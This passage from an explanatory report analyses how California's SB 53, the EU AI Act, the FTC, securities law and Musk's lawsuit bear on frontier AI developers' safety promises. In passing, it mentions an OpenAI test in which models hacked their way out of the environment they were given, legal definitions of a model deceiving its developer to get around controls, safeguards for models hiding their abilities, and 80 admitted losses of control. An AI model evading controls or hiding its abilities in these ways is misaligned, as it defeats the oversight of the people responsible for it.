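- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally
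- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework

Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have breached the third duty if the model was above the computing threshold. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for evaluation, but Google would have struggled to describe a public release that way.

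The duty to report incidents is narrow. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't appear to have met any of these conditions. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, but as KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". California could therefore argue that the fourth definition fits, but it would also have to prove the deception and the increase in risk.

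Even when a company reports an incident, the public won't see the report, because the law exempts it from public records requests. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary.

### Protection for employees who report a breach

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer cannot stop them from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and cannot punish them for doing so. Breaking a safety framework is a violation, so these employees can report that too.

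An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This last requirement is stronger than OpenAI's own policy, which lets the compliance team decide that the board doesn't need to know.

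The protection doesn't cover telling a journalist or a private safety group. Employees outside safety work have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Why an enforceable promise may be a smaller one

SB 53 makes a voluntary document enforceable by requiring the developer to "comply with" the framework it writes for itself. If a company commits in its framework to testing whether every frontier model could help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

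The law specifies which subjects developers must cover but not how strict their commitments must be. A company's lawyers therefore have a good reason to replace "will" with "may", since each firm promise gives the company another way to break the law, and vague wording avoids nearly all of that risk. The company can also easily change the text, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

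OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 and the EU. Its commitments on halting development are weaker than those in OpenAI's older framework, as one would expect if enforcement discouraged ambitious promises. But the new framework is stricter in other ways, so legal caution can't explain all of the differences.

SB 53 still partly covers the older framework, because it forbids a developer from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework when it knew it wasn't, California could take action over the false statement, even if it couldn't penalize OpenAI for failing to follow the framework.

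A promise with a penalty for breaking it may still be worth more than a stronger one without a penalty. The best remedy would be to write minimum requirements into law. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI itself wrote to Newsom after the Hugging Face attack asking for such requirements, including shutdown controls and independent audits.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Such safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities.

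In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in tests and that the Safety Advisory Group agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

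Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy inconsistently. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it has reached that level. OpenAI also lacked a definitive measure of autonomy, but assumed the model fell short of High. If uncertainty justified caution about cybersecurity, it should have justified caution about autonomy too, especially since the safeguards in question exist for models that hide what they can do.

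SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework therefore helps the company less against a claim that it failed to follow the framework, because it would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct, not merely sincere. The Midas Project has the better argument on the evidence available, but no court has ruled on it. Bonta's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

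Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had put the same safeguard in place, this time for models it used internally. An early ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex would have settled, before the Hugging Face attack, what the framework required.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets minimum duties that apply regardless of what a company promises. They cover any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Each developer must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

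Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral signed all three. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

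Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if it hasn't caused a death or $1 billion in damage. This commitment fits the Hugging Face attack much better than SB 53 does, although OpenAI could argue that an unreleased research model wasn't on the EU market.

Open source models get a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open and the weights are public, the developer doesn't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other businesses. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and it loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

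These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it. Such investigations usually start with requests for information, which the Commission need not announce, so four months without a large fine would be weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be.

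### What the court decided in Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit he had funded into a commercial business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping. Musk wanted $150 billion for charity, an end to the for-profit structure and Altman's removal from the board. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control.

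After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit as three years. Musk therefore needed to show that he couldn't reasonably have known of his claims before 2021. By then, OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company, taken $1 billion from Microsoft and begun selling access to GPT-3.

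AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory jury's finding on May 18, 2026, and dismissed the claims. Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, so OpenAI's win does not mean that the court approved its restructuring.

Musk said he would appeal, according to Murray and Andhov (2026) in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. They expect an appeal court to consider only a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person should have realised that OpenAI had changed. The judge has said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Federal appeals often take more than a year. Even if Musk won, he would probably get a new trial rather than a ruling on OpenAI's mission.

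Law professors Murray and Andhov conclude that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Musk's lawsuit was an unusually bad test, since he owned a competitor and had left OpenAI's board years earlier. But few other people could have claimed that OpenAI broke a promise to them personally, and fewer still could have paid for the trial. The dismissal doesn't stop a state from bringing its own case, though California and Delaware would find it awkward to challenge a restructuring they had agreed not to oppose.

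The lawsuit also produced useful information. Zico Kolter testified about delayed models, and Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It has long held that a company deceives its customers when it breaks its published privacy policy, and it could apply the same reasoning to a published promise about safety.

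On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Marketing documents are useful in a deception case because they let the FTC compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

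The source also said that the FTC planned to question executives and send demands to outside AI organisations, which might include safety assessors. By October 26 the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), published the day Anthropic pitched its stock market listing.

None of this means either company broke the law. If the FTC finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. An order would be useful against a company that keeps making similar promises, because the company could be fined for breaking the next one.

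### Promises in a listing prospectus

A company that lists its shares becomes responsible to investors for what it tells them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a false statement or left out something important. They don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

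Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose its prospectus had falsely said that it ran a certain safety test on every model, and the shares fell to $63 when the truth came out. Investors could claim $20 a share, or about $19.6 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall had another cause.

This is by far the largest potential payment for a false statement about safety, but it protects investors, not the public. If the share price didn't fall, investors would have little to claim, however dangerous it was to skip the test. And a prospectus mostly lists what might go wrong, so a company can protect itself by admitting there that it may not follow its safety policy. As under SB 53, a company faces the least legal risk if it promises little.

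The SEC can bring cases too, and it can question a company's draft prospectus before shares go on sale. *OpenAI Report Card* says that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public, and that a House committee is also investigating.

### A fine compared with a year's revenue

OpenAI had more than $20 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Murray and Andhov. The table uses $20 billion, so the percentages for SB 53 are slightly too high.

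| Penalty | Calculation | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | Legal maximum | $1 million | 0.005% |
| Eighty violations of SB 53 | 80 × $1 million | $80 million | 0.4% |
| Largest fine under the EU's AI Act | 3% × $20 billion | $600 million | 3% |

OpenAI earned about $38,000 a minute, so the maximum fine for one violation equals 26 minutes of revenue. The same share of a $60,000 income would be $3. The second row shows the total if each of OpenAI's 80 admitted losses of control were a separate violation and drew the maximum penalty, which is very unlikely. Even then, the company would owe less than two days' revenue.

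A developer deciding whether to delay a model would compare the fine with the cost of waiting. OpenAI took in about $385 million a week in 2025. If a one-week delay cost it 1% of that, or $3.85 million, breaking its framework once and paying the maximum fine of $1 million would be cheaper. The company would also face legal costs, bad publicity and perhaps an injunction under another law, which are more likely than the fine to change its mind. The $1 million limit is reasonable for a late report but far too low for knowingly releasing a dangerous model.
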